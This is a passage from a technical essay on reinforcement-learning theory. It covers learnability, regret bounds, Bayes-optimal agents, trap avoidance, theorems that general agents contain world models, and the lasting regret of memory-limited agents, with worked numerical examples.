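This can fail for uncountable classes. Suppose an agent has to guess the next bit of a fixed infinite sequence, with a loss of 1 for each wrong guess, and the class contains every possible sequence. Guesses have no after-effects, so there are no traps, and every finite set of sequences is learnable. But if a fair coin determines the sequence, any policy is wrong half the time on average, so its regret averaged over all sequences is 1/2 at every horizon. If its regret tended to 0 for every sequence, this average would also tend to 0, so the class is not learnable. The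 class of all bandits with K actions is also uncountable, but explore-then-commit learns it because the agent can learn nearly everything it needs to know about a bandit from a moderate number of tries. In contrast, it can't learn anything about the next bit of an arbitrary sequence from the first thousand.

### Value-stable environments

The policies built in these proofs depend on the agent's horizon. In *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, Ryabko and Hutter (2008) look for a single policy that doesn't depend on the horizon and whose average reward converges to the best possible in every environment of the class. The environments don't need to have states, and each observation may depend on the entire history.

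The proposed condition, *value-stability*, concerns how quickly an agent can recover from early mistakes. Suppose Ben plays optimally from the start, while Anna makes k arbitrary moves before she finds out which environment she is in and begins to play well. The environment is value-stable if Anna can catch up with Ben's rate of reward after losing an amount that becomes negligible relative to k as k grows. Losing √k is acceptable, because after 10,000 bad turns it comes to only 100 turns' worth of reward, but losing k/10 is not. The chance of a larger shortfall must also fall quickly as Anna keeps playing, at the same rate whatever her first k moves were.

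The speed of recovery matters because an agent that doesn't know its horizon may have to keep experimenting forever. If every mistake, however late, could set it back by a tenth of its life so far, its average reward might never settle at the best level. Without the condition on speed, Ryabko and Hutter prove only that the agent's average reward repeatedly comes close to the optimum.

Such a policy provably exists for any countable class of value-stable environments. In deterministic environments, the agent acts on the first hypothesis in its list that fits the evidence. From time to time, it picks another hypothesis under which a higher average reward is achievable, and tries to get that reward. If it fails, it crosses that hypothesis off and moves on to the next. If it succeeds, it alternates between the two hypotheses with ever stricter targets. Since they disagree about the best achievable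 average, the evidence eventually rules out at least one of them. In random environments, there may be no single observation that refutes a hypothesis, so the agent compares the probability of the whole history under the hypothesis with its probability under a mixture of all the hypotheses, and drops the hypothesis when the ratio falls too low.

An MDP is value-stable if the agent can return to any state after any history. Ryabko and Hutter also construct value-stable environments that no finite-state POMDP can reproduce, so their result covers environments outside the classes of Jaksch and Even-Dar. They left open which conditions are necessary and sufficient for learning when the class may be uncountable.

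## What does learnability tell us about how an agent will behave?

Learnability is a property of a class of environments, so predicting how a particular agent will behave takes two more steps. First, we need a way to build agents whose regret vanishes in every environment of a learnable class, and Bayes-optimality provides one. Second, we need to show that low regret limits how often the agent acts badly.

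### Low regret on average and in every environment

A low Bayesian regret can hide an environment in which the agent does terribly. In the limit of long horizons this can't happen, provided that the class is countable and the prior has *full support*, meaning that it gives every environment in the class a probability above zero. For any family of policies πᵧ, *the Bayesian regret tends to 0 as γ tends to 1 if and only if the regret tends to 0 in every environment of the class.*

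Let ζ(e) be the prior probability of environment e. Regret is never negative, so no single term of the average can exceed the whole average. Therefore

Reg(πᵧ, e, γ) ≤ (Bayesian regret of πᵧ) / ζ(e).

For a given environment e, ζ(e) is a fixed positive number, so if the Bayesian regret tends to 0, the regret in e does too. For example, if the Bayesian regret is 0.0001, the regret in an environment with prior probability 1% is at most 0.01. The factor 1/ζ(e) can be very large for improbable environments, but it doesn't affect the limit.

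For the other direction, suppose the regret tends to 0 in every environment, and let ε > 0. Since the prior probabilities add up to 1, some finite set of environments has a total probability of at least 1 − ε/2. The remaining environments add at most ε/2 to the Bayesian regret, because regret is never above 1. Since the set is finite, the regret is below ε/2 in all of its environments once γ is close enough to 1, and the Bayesian regret is then below ε.

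The doors that open with probability 1 in 10ⁿ per push illustrate this second half. Suppose door n has a prior probability of 1/2ⁿ. An agent with a horizon of a million turns that gives up after 1,000 pushes can do badly if it faces door 4 or any later door, but these doors have a total prior probability of only 1/8. With a longer horizon, the doors where the agent can do badly are further down the list and have a smaller total prior probability.

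The theorem can't extend to uncountable classes as it stands, because uncountably many positive probabilities can't add up to 1.

### Why Bayes-optimal agents learn

The second theorem is a short consequence of the first. *If a countable class is learnable and the prior has full support, then every family of Bayes-optimal policies learns the class.*

Since the class is learnable, some family of policies has vanishing regret in every environment. By the first theorem, its Bayesian regret also vanishes. At each γ, the Bayes-optimal policy has the lowest Bayesian regret of all policies, so its Bayesian regret vanishes as well. By the other direction of the first theorem, the Bayes-optimal policy's regret therefore vanishes in every environment.

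The proof requires no analysis of how the Bayes-optimal agent explores. An agent that minimizes average loss over a long life will explore as much as it needs to, because otherwise some other policy would have a lower average. In the earlier example with a 90% prior on hypothesis A, "always lever 1" has a Bayesian regret of 0.05 at every horizon, so it can't be Bayes-optimal at long horizons. A Bayes-optimal agent also starts with lever 1, but switches to lever 2 if the first two pulls fail. Each failure is 3.5 times as likely under B as under A, so two failures shift the odds from 9 to 1 for A to about 1.4 to 1 for B.

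*Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* contains an earlier theorem of the same kind about average value over a growing finite horizon. If some policy converges to the best achievable average in every environment of a class, the Bayes-optimal policy does too.

The conclusion fails without learnability. An agent that gives X-heaven a probability of 60% and Y-heaven 40% will press X, and its regret in Y-heaven is 1 at every horizon. The same paper proves that a Bayes-optimal policy is *Pareto-optimal* for any class of environments, meaning that no other policy does better in one environment without doing worse in another. But this is a weak property. Every policy has it in the two-button case, including a coin toss, because any change that helps in X-heaven hurts by the same amount in Y-heaven.

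### From regret to single actions

To see what regret means for conduct, we divide it among the agent's actions. Fix an environment e. For a history h, let V(h) be the lowest expected discounted loss that any policy can achieve from that point on, counting the current turn with weight 1, the next with weight γ, and so on. Let Q(h, a) be the lowest expected loss if the agent takes action a now and acts as well as possible afterwards. The value lost by the action is

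G(h, a) = Q(h, a) − V(h).

G is 0 for the best action and positive for any worse one. It is measured in turns of the worst possible loss, so an action with G = 20 loses as much as 20 such turns.

If hₜ and aₜ are the history and the action on turn t, then

Reg(π, e, γ) = (1 − γ) · E[ Σ γᵗ G(hₜ, aₜ) ], with the sum running over t = 0, 1, 2, …

where the expectation is over the histories that π and e produce. Researchers call this the performance-difference lemma, and *Slowly Changing Adversarial Bandit Algorithms are Efficient for Discounted MDPs* (2022) credits it to Kakade and Langford (2002) and Kakade (2003). *Frequency-Uniform Log-Regret Reinforcement Learning for Diffusions* (2026) gives a finite-horizon version in terms of the value lost by each action. These papers work with states, but the identity holds for any environment if we treat each history as a state of its own.

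The proof, which *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) gives for a closely related form, takes a few lines. By definition, Q(hₜ, aₜ) is the expected value of ℓ(t) + γV(hₜ₊₁). So the expected value lost on turn t is

E[G(hₜ, aₜ)] = E[ℓ(t)] + γE[V(hₜ₊₁)] − E[V(hₜ)].

We multiply each turn's expression by γᵗ and add up over all turns. V(h₁) appears with a plus sign in turn 0 and a minus sign in turn 1, so it cancels, as does every later V. This leaves the policy's expected discounted loss minus V(h₀), the lowest loss achievable from the start. Multiplying by 1 − γ gives the regret.

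This sum counts the full loss from a mistake on the turn when the agent makes it. When the robot breaks its only arm, that action has a very large G. The idle turns afterwards have G = 0, because nothing the robot could do then would be better. In a communicating MDP, no action can lose that much. If the diameter is 50, an action can lose at most 51 turns' worth of value.

### How often a low-regret agent acts badly

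Since every term in the sum is at least 0, low regret leaves little room for large losses. As in the normalised loss, turn t has the weight (1 − γ)γᵗ. Each turn on which the agent gives up at least Δ adds at least Δ times its weight to the regret. Therefore

discounted share of turns with G ≥ Δ ≤ regret / Δ,

where the share is an expected value.

We can check this on the bird that tries each of three levers 300 times and then stays on the best. With a horizon of a million turns, its regret was about 0.00024. Each turn on lever 2 gives up 0.3, and each turn on lever 3 gives up 0.5. For Δ = 0.3, the bound is 0.00024/0.3 = 0.0008, or 800 turns in a million. The bird spends 600 turns on levers 2 and 3. Someone who knew only the bird's regret could have predicted that it would spend at most 800 turns' worth of its life on levers that give up 0.3 or more.

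For traps, we count actions instead of shares of time. Suppose a trap costs a share c of lifetime value, so that G is at least c/(1 − γ). The factor 1 − γ then cancels, and

expected discounted number of trap actions ≤ regret / c.

An action on turn t has weight γᵗ. If an agent has a horizon of a million turns and a regret of 0.001, and entering a trap loses half of lifetime value, then the expected discounted number of trap entries is at most 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. Each of the first million turns has a weight of at least about 0.37, so the agent's chance of entering a trap during those turns is at most 0.002/0.37, or about half a percent.

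If the true environment belongs to a learnable countable class, both bounds tend to 0 as the horizon grows for a Bayes-optimal agent whose prior has full support over the class. In the class with the lamp above the correct button, such an agent therefore learns to press that button, even though the other one leads to hell. But the bound on traps does not solve the two-button problem, because the regret there is high in at least one of the two environments.

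### Why theorists prefer statements about all low-regret policies

The second Bayes theorem describes one ideal agent, which we can rarely build. With two actions and two observations, there are about a trillion possible histories of 20 turns, and the best next action may be different after each. An agent that doesn't know which of several MDPs it is in effectively faces a POMDP, because the identity of the true MDP is part of the hidden state, and planning in POMDPs is hard. A rare exception is the bandit with independent levers, where the Bayes-optimal choice is the lever with the highest Gittins index, a score computed separately for each lever.

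Low regret is a more realistic goal than exact Bayes-optimality, and practical algorithms such as UCRL2 provably achieve it. Theorists therefore prefer results of the form "every policy with low regret has property P". Such a result covers the Bayes-optimal agent on a learnable class, UCRL2, and any approximation whose regret is still small. A result about the Bayes-optimal policy alone may fail even for very close approximations. The two bounds in the previous section apply to every low-regret policy, since they depend only on the regret.

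But properties of this kind are harder to find, because some low-regret policies are perverse. Suppose we add a fourth lever that never gives seeds under any of the bird's hypotheses. A Bayes-optimal bird never steps on it, but another bird steps on it on turns 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on forever, and otherwise behaves sensibly. If the second bird's best lever gives seeds with probability 0.8, these steps add about 0.0007 to its regret at a horizon of a million turns, an amount that tends to 0 as the horizon grows. So both birds learn the class, and no theorem about all learning policies can rule out the second bird's habit.

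### What low regret leaves open

A single turn has a weight of at most 1 − γ, which tends to 0 as γ tends to 1. We can therefore take any policy that learns the bandits, make it choose the worst lever on turn 500, or on all of the first thousand turns, and it will still learn them. Learnability rules out early mistakes only if they lose reward on the scale of a lifetime, since the bound on traps applies to early turns as well.

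That bound weakens with time. Consider an agent with a horizon of a million turns that always walks into a trap on turn 7 million. If the trap costs half of the value remaining then, it adds less than 0.0005 to the agent's regret, because turn 7 million has only about 0.09% of the weight of turn 0. If the discount represents mortality, the agent will probably be dead by then, but if it is still running, the guarantee is of little use.

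A few severe mistakes can also produce the same regret as many slight ones. Ten early actions that each lose 100 turns' worth of value add about 0.001 to regret at a horizon of a million, and so do 10,000 early actions that each lose 0.1. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (2017) gives the example of a system that chooses drug treatments, where rare severe complications and frequent minor side effects can add up to the same regret. It also notes that an algorithm with the best possible regret may keep making mistakes forever.

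The paper proposes a stronger guarantee for episodic learning. A *PAC* ("probably approximately correct") bound limits, with high probability, the number of episodes in which the agent falls short of the best policy by more than a fixed ε. An agent can satisfy this bound and then stop learning, leaving a small loss in every later episode. The proposed *uniform-PAC* bound limits the number of episodes with a loss above ε for every ε at once, and it also implies low regret with high probability. But it relies on episodes, so it doesn't directly apply to an agent that acts only once.

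Finally, G measures only what the agent loses by its own loss function. If two actions are equally good by that function, low regret puts no limit on how often the agent chooses either. Suppose a delivery robot can take a road or drive through someone's garden, and both routes take equally long. If its loss counts only delivery times, it can damage the garden every day and still have a regret of 0.

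### What does low regret imply about an agent's inner structure?

A bird that always stays on lever 1 has no regret if lever 1 is the best, even if it doesn't know whether lever 3 works 30% of the time or 10%. Low regret for a single loss function can therefore require very little knowledge of the world. Some recent theorems reach stronger conclusions by assuming that the agent does well on many different goals.

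Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models* (conference title *General agents need world models*), prove that such an agent's policy contains an approximate model of its environment. They assume that the environment is a finite, communicating MDP with at least two actions, and that the agent always sees the current state. The policy is deterministic and takes a goal as an extra input. A goal is either a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching some state eventually or on the next turn, or a choice between several sequences. For example, a maintenance robot's goal might be to either repair a machine in a given series of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm. A goal's *depth* is the length of its longest sequence.

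The agent counts as competent if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues then recover the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to another given state. Their estimate differs from P by at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

We can offer the agent bets. Suppose we want to know how often a push opens a certain door. We ask the robot to push the door 100 times, which it can do because the environment is communicating, so it can always return to the door for another push. Before it starts, the robot raises its left arm, in which case it succeeds if the door opens at most 30 times, or its right arm, in which case it succeeds if the door opens more than 30 times. A competent robot raises the arm for the more likely outcome. We repeat this with every threshold from 0 to 100, and the threshold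 at which the robot changes arms is roughly how often it "expects" the door to open.

For P = 0.5, a depth of 101 and δ = 0.1, the bound on the error is about 0.075. Even with δ = 0.9, it falls to about 0.02 at a depth of 10,001. So even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if its guarantee extends to very long goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that even an optimal policy gives no useful bound on any of these probabilities if the agent pursues only immediate goals.

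They also tested the method on agents trained in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every depth, the agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. Even so, the average error of the recovered model shrank roughly as 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This suggests that the worst-case assumption is stronger than necessary, though the evidence comes from a single small environment.

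The theorem is weakest for rare events. If P is 0.001, the error bound at a depth of 101 with δ = 0.1 is about 0.005, five times the probability. So a competent agent may have learned nothing about an unlikely but important transition. The theorem also assumes that the environment is communicating, so it doesn't cover traps.

Richens and colleagues conclude that no one can train a general agent without it learning a world model, but they note that the theorem establishes only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. This caveat matters more when the agent sees only part of the world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to that case and to policies that randomise, if δ is below 1/2. The bound is needed because an agent that always tosses a coin between the two arms achieves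 at least half of the best possible success rate, and its choices reveal nothing. The extension holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Such an agent can succeed by moving at random after its first action, and only the choice of that first action depends on P.

Cifuentes attributes this odd result to the goals referring to hidden states, which lets an agent achieve a goal without noticing. If the goals referred only to observations, an optimal agent wouldn't need to know the underlying world. The result might also fail if the agent had to achieve its goals quickly, since wandering at random would no longer be optimal.

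### Average regret and the need for memory

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces the worst case with an average over tests and also allows policies that randomise. The starting point is a bet on whether some event will happen. Suppose the likelier side has probability 1/2 + m, and the agent picks the other side with probability w. Its regret on the bet, as a share of the best possible chance of success, is

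w · 4m / (1 + 2m).

If the better side wins 75% of the time and the agent's regret is 0.02, the agent picks the wrong side with probability 3%. The more reward a mistake loses, the less often a low-regret agent can make it, which is also what limited how often such an agent gives up Δ.

In fully observed environments, Nayebi recovers the transition probabilities as Richens and colleagues do, but with a weaker guarantee. With 10,000 tries per bet and an average regret of 0.02, the average error is at most about 0.05. More tries alone can't bring this bound below a certain level, because an agent with low average regret may still get some bets wrong every time.

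When the agent sees only part of the world, the bets are about whether it will observe a certain event if it carries out a certain series of actions. Suppose half of the bets have a better side that wins at least 75% of the time, and the average regret over all bets is 0.02. Then the agent picks the wrong side of those bets with an average probability of at most 6%. But the bets show only which side the agent thinks is more likely. An agent that gives the event a probability of 60% bets the same way as one that gives it 80%, and Nayebi constructs two environments that have different probabilities but the same optimal bets.

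We can recover the probabilities themselves by letting the agent choose between betting on the event and a lottery with a known chance of winning. The chance at which the agent starts to prefer the lottery shows how likely it thinks the event is. With K evenly spaced lotteries and an average regret of δ, the mean squared error of the recovered probabilities is at most 2δ + 1/(4K²). For K = 10 and δ = 0.005, the root-mean-square error is at most about 0.11.

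Another theorem concerns memory. Suppose a robot is in one of two corridors that look identical. A left turn leads to the exit 75% of the time in the first corridor and 25% of the time in the second. A robot that doesn't remember how it got there must act the same way in both, so its regret averaged over the two corridors is at least 1/3. An agent with lower regret on such pairs must have something in memory that distinguishes them. Unlike the recovery theorems, this result directly limits how the agent can work internally.

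Nayebi also claims, more ambitiously, that low regret favours a modular memory when the tests fall into separate groups, and internal variables that resemble emotions when the right bets change with lasting shifts in the situation. But the proofs limit only how often the agent's memory can treat two histories alike when they call for opposite, confident bets. A single undivided memory that distinguishes all such histories would satisfy that limit equally well.

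As Nayebi acknowledges, an agent can have low regret without making distinctions that its tasks never test. An agent with one long life can also fail every test and still have low regret, unless the tests make up a substantial part of that life or have lasting effects.

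## When do exact regret bounds matter?

The two theorems about Bayes-optimal agents imply that regret tends to 0 on a learnable class, but they give no rate, so they don't bound the regret after a million turns. UCRL2's bound gives a number for every horizon. Theorists disagree about how much such numbers add to an asymptotic guarantee.

In an essay on what learning guarantees imply about behaviour, Matolcsi leaves exact regret bounds aside because they don't seem to matter for the essay's examples. When discussing whether intelligence has a simple core, Kosoy likewise suggests measuring computing time only up to a polynomial and regret only up to logarithmic factors. But Kosoy's agenda ultimately aims to estimate risk, which requires numbers.

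### Four things called "the bound"

People use "the bound" for four different features of a guarantee, and UCRL2's bound on total regret over T turns illustrates all of them:

34·D·S·√(A·T·log(T/δ)).

The number 34 is the leading constant. The factor D·S·√A is the dependence on the problem, and it makes the bound larger for big worlds and for worlds where it takes a long time to get back. The rate is √T, ignoring the logarithm.

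The last feature is whether the guarantee is *uniform*. A guarantee for a class H is uniform if a single function r(γ), tending to 0 as γ tends to 1, satisfies

Reg(πᵧ, e, γ) ≤ r(γ) for every e in H.

Learnability requires only that each environment e has such a function of its own. UCRL2's guarantee is uniform over MDPs with at most S states, at most A actions and a diameter of at most D. Over all communicating MDPs with S states and A actions it is non-uniform, because their diameters have no upper limit.

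Matolcsi's argument uses none of the four features, while Kosoy's coarse measures drop the constant and keep the rate. The constant can be decisive for anyone with a particular agent in mind. For example, suppose UCRL2 is in a tiny world with 10 states, 2 actions and a diameter of 10, and δ, the chance that the bound fails, is 5%. After a million turns, the bound on its total regret is about 20 million turns' worth of reward, although no agent can lose more than a million. The bound drops below T, the number of turns, only after about 530 million turns, and below 1% of T after about 7.5 trillion. UCRL2 may do much better than this in practice, since the bound covers the worst case, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

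### Why a limit is often enough

An agent with regret r gives up Δ or more on at most a fraction r/Δ of its turns. For any fixed Δ, this fraction tends to 0 as r does. The same is true if the regret is 100r or √r, since both also tend to 0 with r. Any conclusion of the form "in the long run, the agent almost never makes mistakes of this size" therefore follows from learnability alone.

This reasoning requires each environment to stay the same while γ tends to 1, so it breaks down for hypotheses that themselves mention γ.

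Counterexamples also tend to remain possible under a better bound. The bird that steps on a useless lever on turns 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on has lost about 0.8·√T turns' worth of seeds by turn T. If a regret bound grows faster than √T, shrinking its constant doesn't rule this habit out. A guarantee that total regret grows only as log T would rule it out, but could still allow a bird to step on the lever on turns 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. That bird steps on it only 20 times in the first million turns, which fits a logarithmic bound with a large enough constant.

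We can't tighten the bound indefinitely, because learning itself causes regret. An agent must keep testing a lever that looks worse, or it runs a fixed risk of having misjudged that lever permanently. Its total regret therefore grows without limit in some bandits, so a regret bound can't rule out a sufficiently rare bad habit. For example, a bird that steps on the useless lever only on turns 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on does so five times in the first million turns. Ruling out such a bird requires a different kind of assumption, such as exact Bayes-optimality.

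Many of Matolcsi's examples are even harder to exclude, because the policies misbehave only after observations that are very unlikely under every hypothesis. One such policy adds at most about two turns' worth of loss over the agent's whole life, whatever the horizon. No achievable regret bound is tight enough to rule out a loss that small, so Matolcsi is right that exact bounds don't matter for examples of this kind.

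### Equal limits, different speeds

The rate matters when we ask about a particular horizon. Suppose each wrong action adds 0.1 to the agent's total regret, and its average regret over T turns is at most a power of T with a leading constant of 1. The table shows how many turns the agent can spend on the wrong action within this bound.

| Regret per turn | At a thousand turns | At a million | At a billion | Turns needed for a 1% limit |
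|---|---|---|---|---|
| T^(−1/2) | 32% | 1% | 0.03% | 1 million |
| T^(−1/3) | no limit | 10% | 1% | 1 billion |
| T^(−1/4) | no limit | 32% | 6% | 1 trillion |
| T^(−1/5) | no limit | 63% | 16% | 1 quadrillion |

The first row shows UCRL2's rate, the second shows roughly the rate of explore-then-commit on bandits, and the third shows the rate of Kosoy's 2019 algorithm, whose total regret grows as the three-quarter power of the horizon. The rows are equivalent in the limit, because regret per turn tends to 0 in each. At a million turns, however, regret per turn is 0.001 in the first row and 0.01 in the second, so an agent in the second row may spend ten times as many turns on the wrong action as an agent in the first.

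A large constant can cancel the advantage of a faster rate. If the wrong action loses 0.1 per turn, a per-turn regret bound of 100·T^(−1/2) allows the agent to choose it on every one of a million turns. A bound of T^(−1/3) limits it to 10% of those turns. The two bounds are equal at a trillion turns, so an agent that runs for fewer turns has a better guarantee from the algorithm with the slower rate.

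The rate can also depend on whether the guarantee must be uniform. In a bandit with two levers whose probabilities of giving a seed differ by 0.1, or by any other fixed amount, a good algorithm's total regret grows only as log T. But smaller differences take longer to detect, and at any horizon of T turns, some pairs of levers differ by only about 1/√T. For a million turns, the probabilities might be 0.500 and 0.501. A million tries are barely enough to tell these levers apart, so the agent can easily spend half its turns on the worse one and lose about 500 seeds. A uniform bound has to cover such nearly equal pairs at every horizon, so it must grow as √T, even though regret on any fixed pair can grow as only log T.

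### Uniform and non-uniform guarantees

For a finite class of environments, the distinction between a separate regret bound for each environment and a uniform bound does not affect the limit. If regret tends to 0 in each of a hundred environments, the largest of the hundred regrets also tends to 0, and it is a uniform bound.

For an infinite class of environments, a designer needs an exact regret bound to plan with a learnability guarantee. Suppose door n opens with a probability of 1 in 10ⁿ per push. A designer who doesn't know which door the agent faces can't say how long the agent must run. A uniform guarantee, which gives one horizon for every environment in the class, would let the designer know this in advance.

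A prior partly makes up for this. If door n again has a prior probability of 1/2ⁿ, the first ten doors together have a probability of about 99.9%. A finite set of doors has a uniform bound, so the designer can choose a horizon that is long enough with that probability. But this horizon is impractically long. The agent needs several times 10¹⁰ pushes to open the tenth door reliably, so if it gives up after √N pushes in a life of N turns, it has to live for roughly 10²¹ turns.

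According to Kosoy, a uniform regret bound is typically possible only with a limit on the complexity of the hypotheses. Without such a limit, theorists can let the bound for each hypothesis depend on its complexity, or they can bound the Bayesian regret. A bound on the Bayesian regret also bounds the regret in each hypothesis e, after multiplying by 1/ζ(e), where ζ(e) is the prior probability of e.

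That factor quickly becomes large. A hypothesis that takes 20 bits to describe might have a prior probability of 2^(−20), about one in a million. Guaranteeing a regret of at most 1% under this hypothesis requires a Bayesian regret of at most 0.01 × 2^(−20), or about 10^(−8). If the Bayesian regret shrinks as T^(−1/2), reaching that level takes about 10¹⁶ turns.

The inequality behind this calculation is often loose, but an unlikely hypothesis can take a long time to learn in any case. For example, suppose an agent faces a safe with a 20-bit code and can try one code per turn. Its loss is 1 until the safe opens and 0 from then on, and it considers all 1,048,576 codes equally likely. There are no traps, but each wrong code rules out only itself, so the agent needs about half a million tries on average. At a horizon of a million turns, its regret is about 0.38 averaged over the codes and about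 0.65 for the code it tries last. Regret for the last code falls to 1% at a horizon of about 100 million turns. That is far less than 10¹⁶, but the required horizon grows in proportion to the number of codes, so each extra bit doubles it.

Prediction is much cheaper. Suppose the agent has to guess the next bit of a sequence, again and again, and considers about a million sequences possible. If it always guesses with the majority of the sequences that still fit, each wrong guess rules out at least half of them. It therefore makes at most 20 errors in total, and every further bit of complexity adds one. Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe a more general bound for predictions that take the form of probabilities. If the agent scores the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, the average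 regret of the best predictor over T turns is at most

entropy of what it has to learn / T.

A million equally likely possibilities have an entropy of about 14 in natural units, so the average regret over a million predictions is at most 0.000014.

These prediction guarantees are also non-uniform, because rules can be arbitrarily complex and no single limit on the number of errors holds for all of them. Solomonoff's predictor has such a guarantee, which is still useful because the number of errors grows only with the length of the rule. A non-uniform guarantee for an acting agent can be weaker, as the example of the safe shows.

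### Worlds that are learnable in name only

A communicating world can take longer to cross than the agent has to live. Suppose an agent has to climb a wall with 20 holds. Each attempt to reach the next hold succeeds with probability 1/2, and a miss drops the agent to the ground. Let E(n) be the expected number of attempts needed to reach hold n. The agent first has to get to hold n − 1, then makes one more attempt, and half the time has to start over. So

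E(n) = E(n−1) + 1 + ½E(n), which gives E(n) = 2E(n−1) + 2.

With E(0) = 0, the solution is E(n) = 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2. For 20 holds, this is 2,097,150 attempts.

The agent can let go at any time and will eventually get back up, so this MDP is communicating, and it has only 21 states. We can't use learnability to distinguish it from a ring of 21 rooms with doors in both directions, which has the same number of states and a diameter of 10.

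Suppose the loss is 0 at the top of the wall and 1 everywhere else. An agent that lets go at the top loses about 68% of its remaining value if its horizon is a million turns, and about 0.2% if its horizon is a billion. As with the cell whose door rarely opens, letting go is nearly as bad as a trap for the agent with the shorter horizon, although it is not one.

Kosoy calls such harmful but reversible mistakes "quasi-traps" and objects that they dominate the known bounds. Most bounds for agents without resets contain a parameter for how bad a mistake can be, such as the diameter, the bias span, or the *mixing time*, which is roughly how long it takes until where the agent started no longer matters. The worst possible mistake then determines the guarantee for everything the agent does.

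Suppose the rooms of a large building are never more than 10 turns apart, but one room has a pit that takes a million turns to climb out of. The pit raises the diameter from 10 to at least a million, which multiplies UCRL2's bound by at least 100,000. This increase seems far too large. If the agent falls into the pit three times, it loses about three million turns, but this is a one-off loss that doesn't depend on errors elsewhere in the building. An agent that can recognise the pit from a distance can avoid even this loss.

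Kosoy hopes for bounds that depend on how common harmful departures from the best course are, instead of on the single worst one. An agent should be optimistic about uncertainties it can resolve with little loss and pessimistic about those that would take a large loss to resolve. UCRL2 is optimistic about everything, so it would explore the pit if there might be a reward at the bottom. Kosoy expects the alternative to give faster learning from less data, but offers it as a research direction, not a theorem.

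A related complaint is that known bounds typically require the agent to live for many multiples of the mixing time, or of the time between resets, as if it could learn only by trial and error. An agent that builds a model of its world should be able to work out some consequences, such as those of falling into a pit, without having to experience them. Kosoy suggests that better bounds could exploit regularities such as the separation between fast and slow processes, which let an agent study one level of the world without understanding all the others.

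### Risk and computing time

Kosoy describes the agenda's results so far as coarse and qualitative, and its final aim as a quantitative theory of risk. For AI, the theory would provide estimates of quantities such as the probability that a system doesn't pursue the goals its designers intended. Kosoy expects these estimates to have wide margins of error, because some of the inputs must come from observation.

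A limit can't provide such estimates. Suppose a trap takes half of the agent's lifetime value, and a designer wants the expected discounted number of trap entries to be at most 1 in 10,000. The regret then has to be at most 0.00005. If the designer knows only that regret tends to 0, they know that some horizon is long enough, but not whether the agent's is. Kosoy compares this with the study of algorithms, where researchers usually start with how computing time grows for very large inputs, although they ultimately care about inputs of a particular size.

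Learnability also sets no limit on computing time, since its definition allows any rule that turns histories into actions. Kosoy calls an algorithm *weakly feasible* if its running time grows as a polynomial in the number of hypotheses. Such a running time is acceptable for a million hypotheses, which 20 bits can describe, but not for the 10³⁰ hypotheses that 100 bits can describe. A *strongly feasible* algorithm handles the full space of hypotheses in polynomial time. According to Kosoy, theorists have achieved strong feasibility only in narrow settings, such as MDPs with few states.

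Kosoy notes that finding a Bayes-optimal policy for a collection of MDPs that may contain traps is NP-hard in the number of states and hypotheses, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it unless P = NP. Checking whether a given prior is learnable is also NP-hard. A theorem may therefore guarantee that the Bayes-optimal agent learns a class even when it is intractable to compute what that agent would do or to check whether the theorem applies.

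Kosoy wants researchers to settle first what an agent can learn with unlimited computing power, then what is weakly feasible, and then what is strongly feasible. This order makes sense because an impossibility proof for unlimited agents also covers limited ones. But a positive result for unlimited agents may not hold for limited ones, and "polynomial" is a coarse measure, since an algorithm that needs n¹⁰ steps is polynomial but takes 10³⁰ steps for n = 1,000.

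### Agents whose regret never vanishes

Researchers in continual learning, which studies agents that never finish learning, raise a more basic objection to reasoning about regret in the limit. A real agent has limited memory and computing power, and Kumar and colleagues argue that its regret typically doesn't vanish, even in a world that never changes.

The paper's example is a stream of bits. The first bit is random, and each later bit differs from the one before with a fixed probability p that the agent doesn't know. On each turn, the agent predicts the next bit and gets a reward of 1 if it is right. An agent with unlimited memory can count how often the bits flip. It eventually predicts a flip if p is above 1/2 and a repetition otherwise, so its regret vanishes.

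Now suppose the agent can store only one bit. If it uses that bit to remember the latest observation, it cannot record whether flips or repetitions are more common, and has to rely on its prior. If every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely, this agent is right half the time on average. If it knew p, it would be right 75% of the time on average, so the regret stays at 0.25 forever.

Kumar and colleagues present this as the best use of a single bit, but another one-bit agent does better under this prior. It predicts 0 after correctly predicting a 1, and predicts 1 otherwise. It has to remember only its last prediction, and it is right about 54% of the time. But no one-bit agent can eliminate its regret for every p. After correctly predicting a 0, the agent should predict 0 again if repetitions are more common than flips, and 1 if flips are more common. One bit can't store both the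 last prediction and which of the two is more common.

This doesn't contradict the learnability theorems, which put no limit on memory. The class of these bit streams is learnable, but no one-bit agent learns it. Since the regret of such an agent doesn't vanish, only the size of the remaining regret distinguishes a good design from a bad one.

The size of that regret depends on what we compare the agent with. If we compare the one-bit agent with the best one-bit agent instead of one that knows p, the lasting regret may disappear. Kumar and colleagues give a similar example with a sequence of biased coin tosses. A predictor that learns the coin's bias has vanishing regret relative to someone who knows the bias, but not relative to someone who knows every future toss. Relative to someone who knows nothing extra, its regret is 0 from the first toss. They conclude that a reasonable standard must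 account for the agent's limits, and that in continual learning there is often no obvious standard.

### How large the lasting loss can be

*Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (Dong, Van Roy and Zhou, 2021) proves bounds on the lasting loss of a limited agent. The agent uses a fixed rule to reduce its history to one of finitely many *agent states*, such as "customer present" or "no customer", instead of storing the whole history. It keeps a running estimate of the long-term value of each action in each agent state, adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried, and takes the action with the highest score. It plans further ahead over time.

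The reduction loses information, because two histories with different best actions can lead to the same agent state. Dong and colleagues measure this loss as *distortion*. For each agent state and action, they compare the best value achievable after taking that action across all histories that lead to that state. The distortion is the largest difference over all states, actions and sufficiently long planning horizons.

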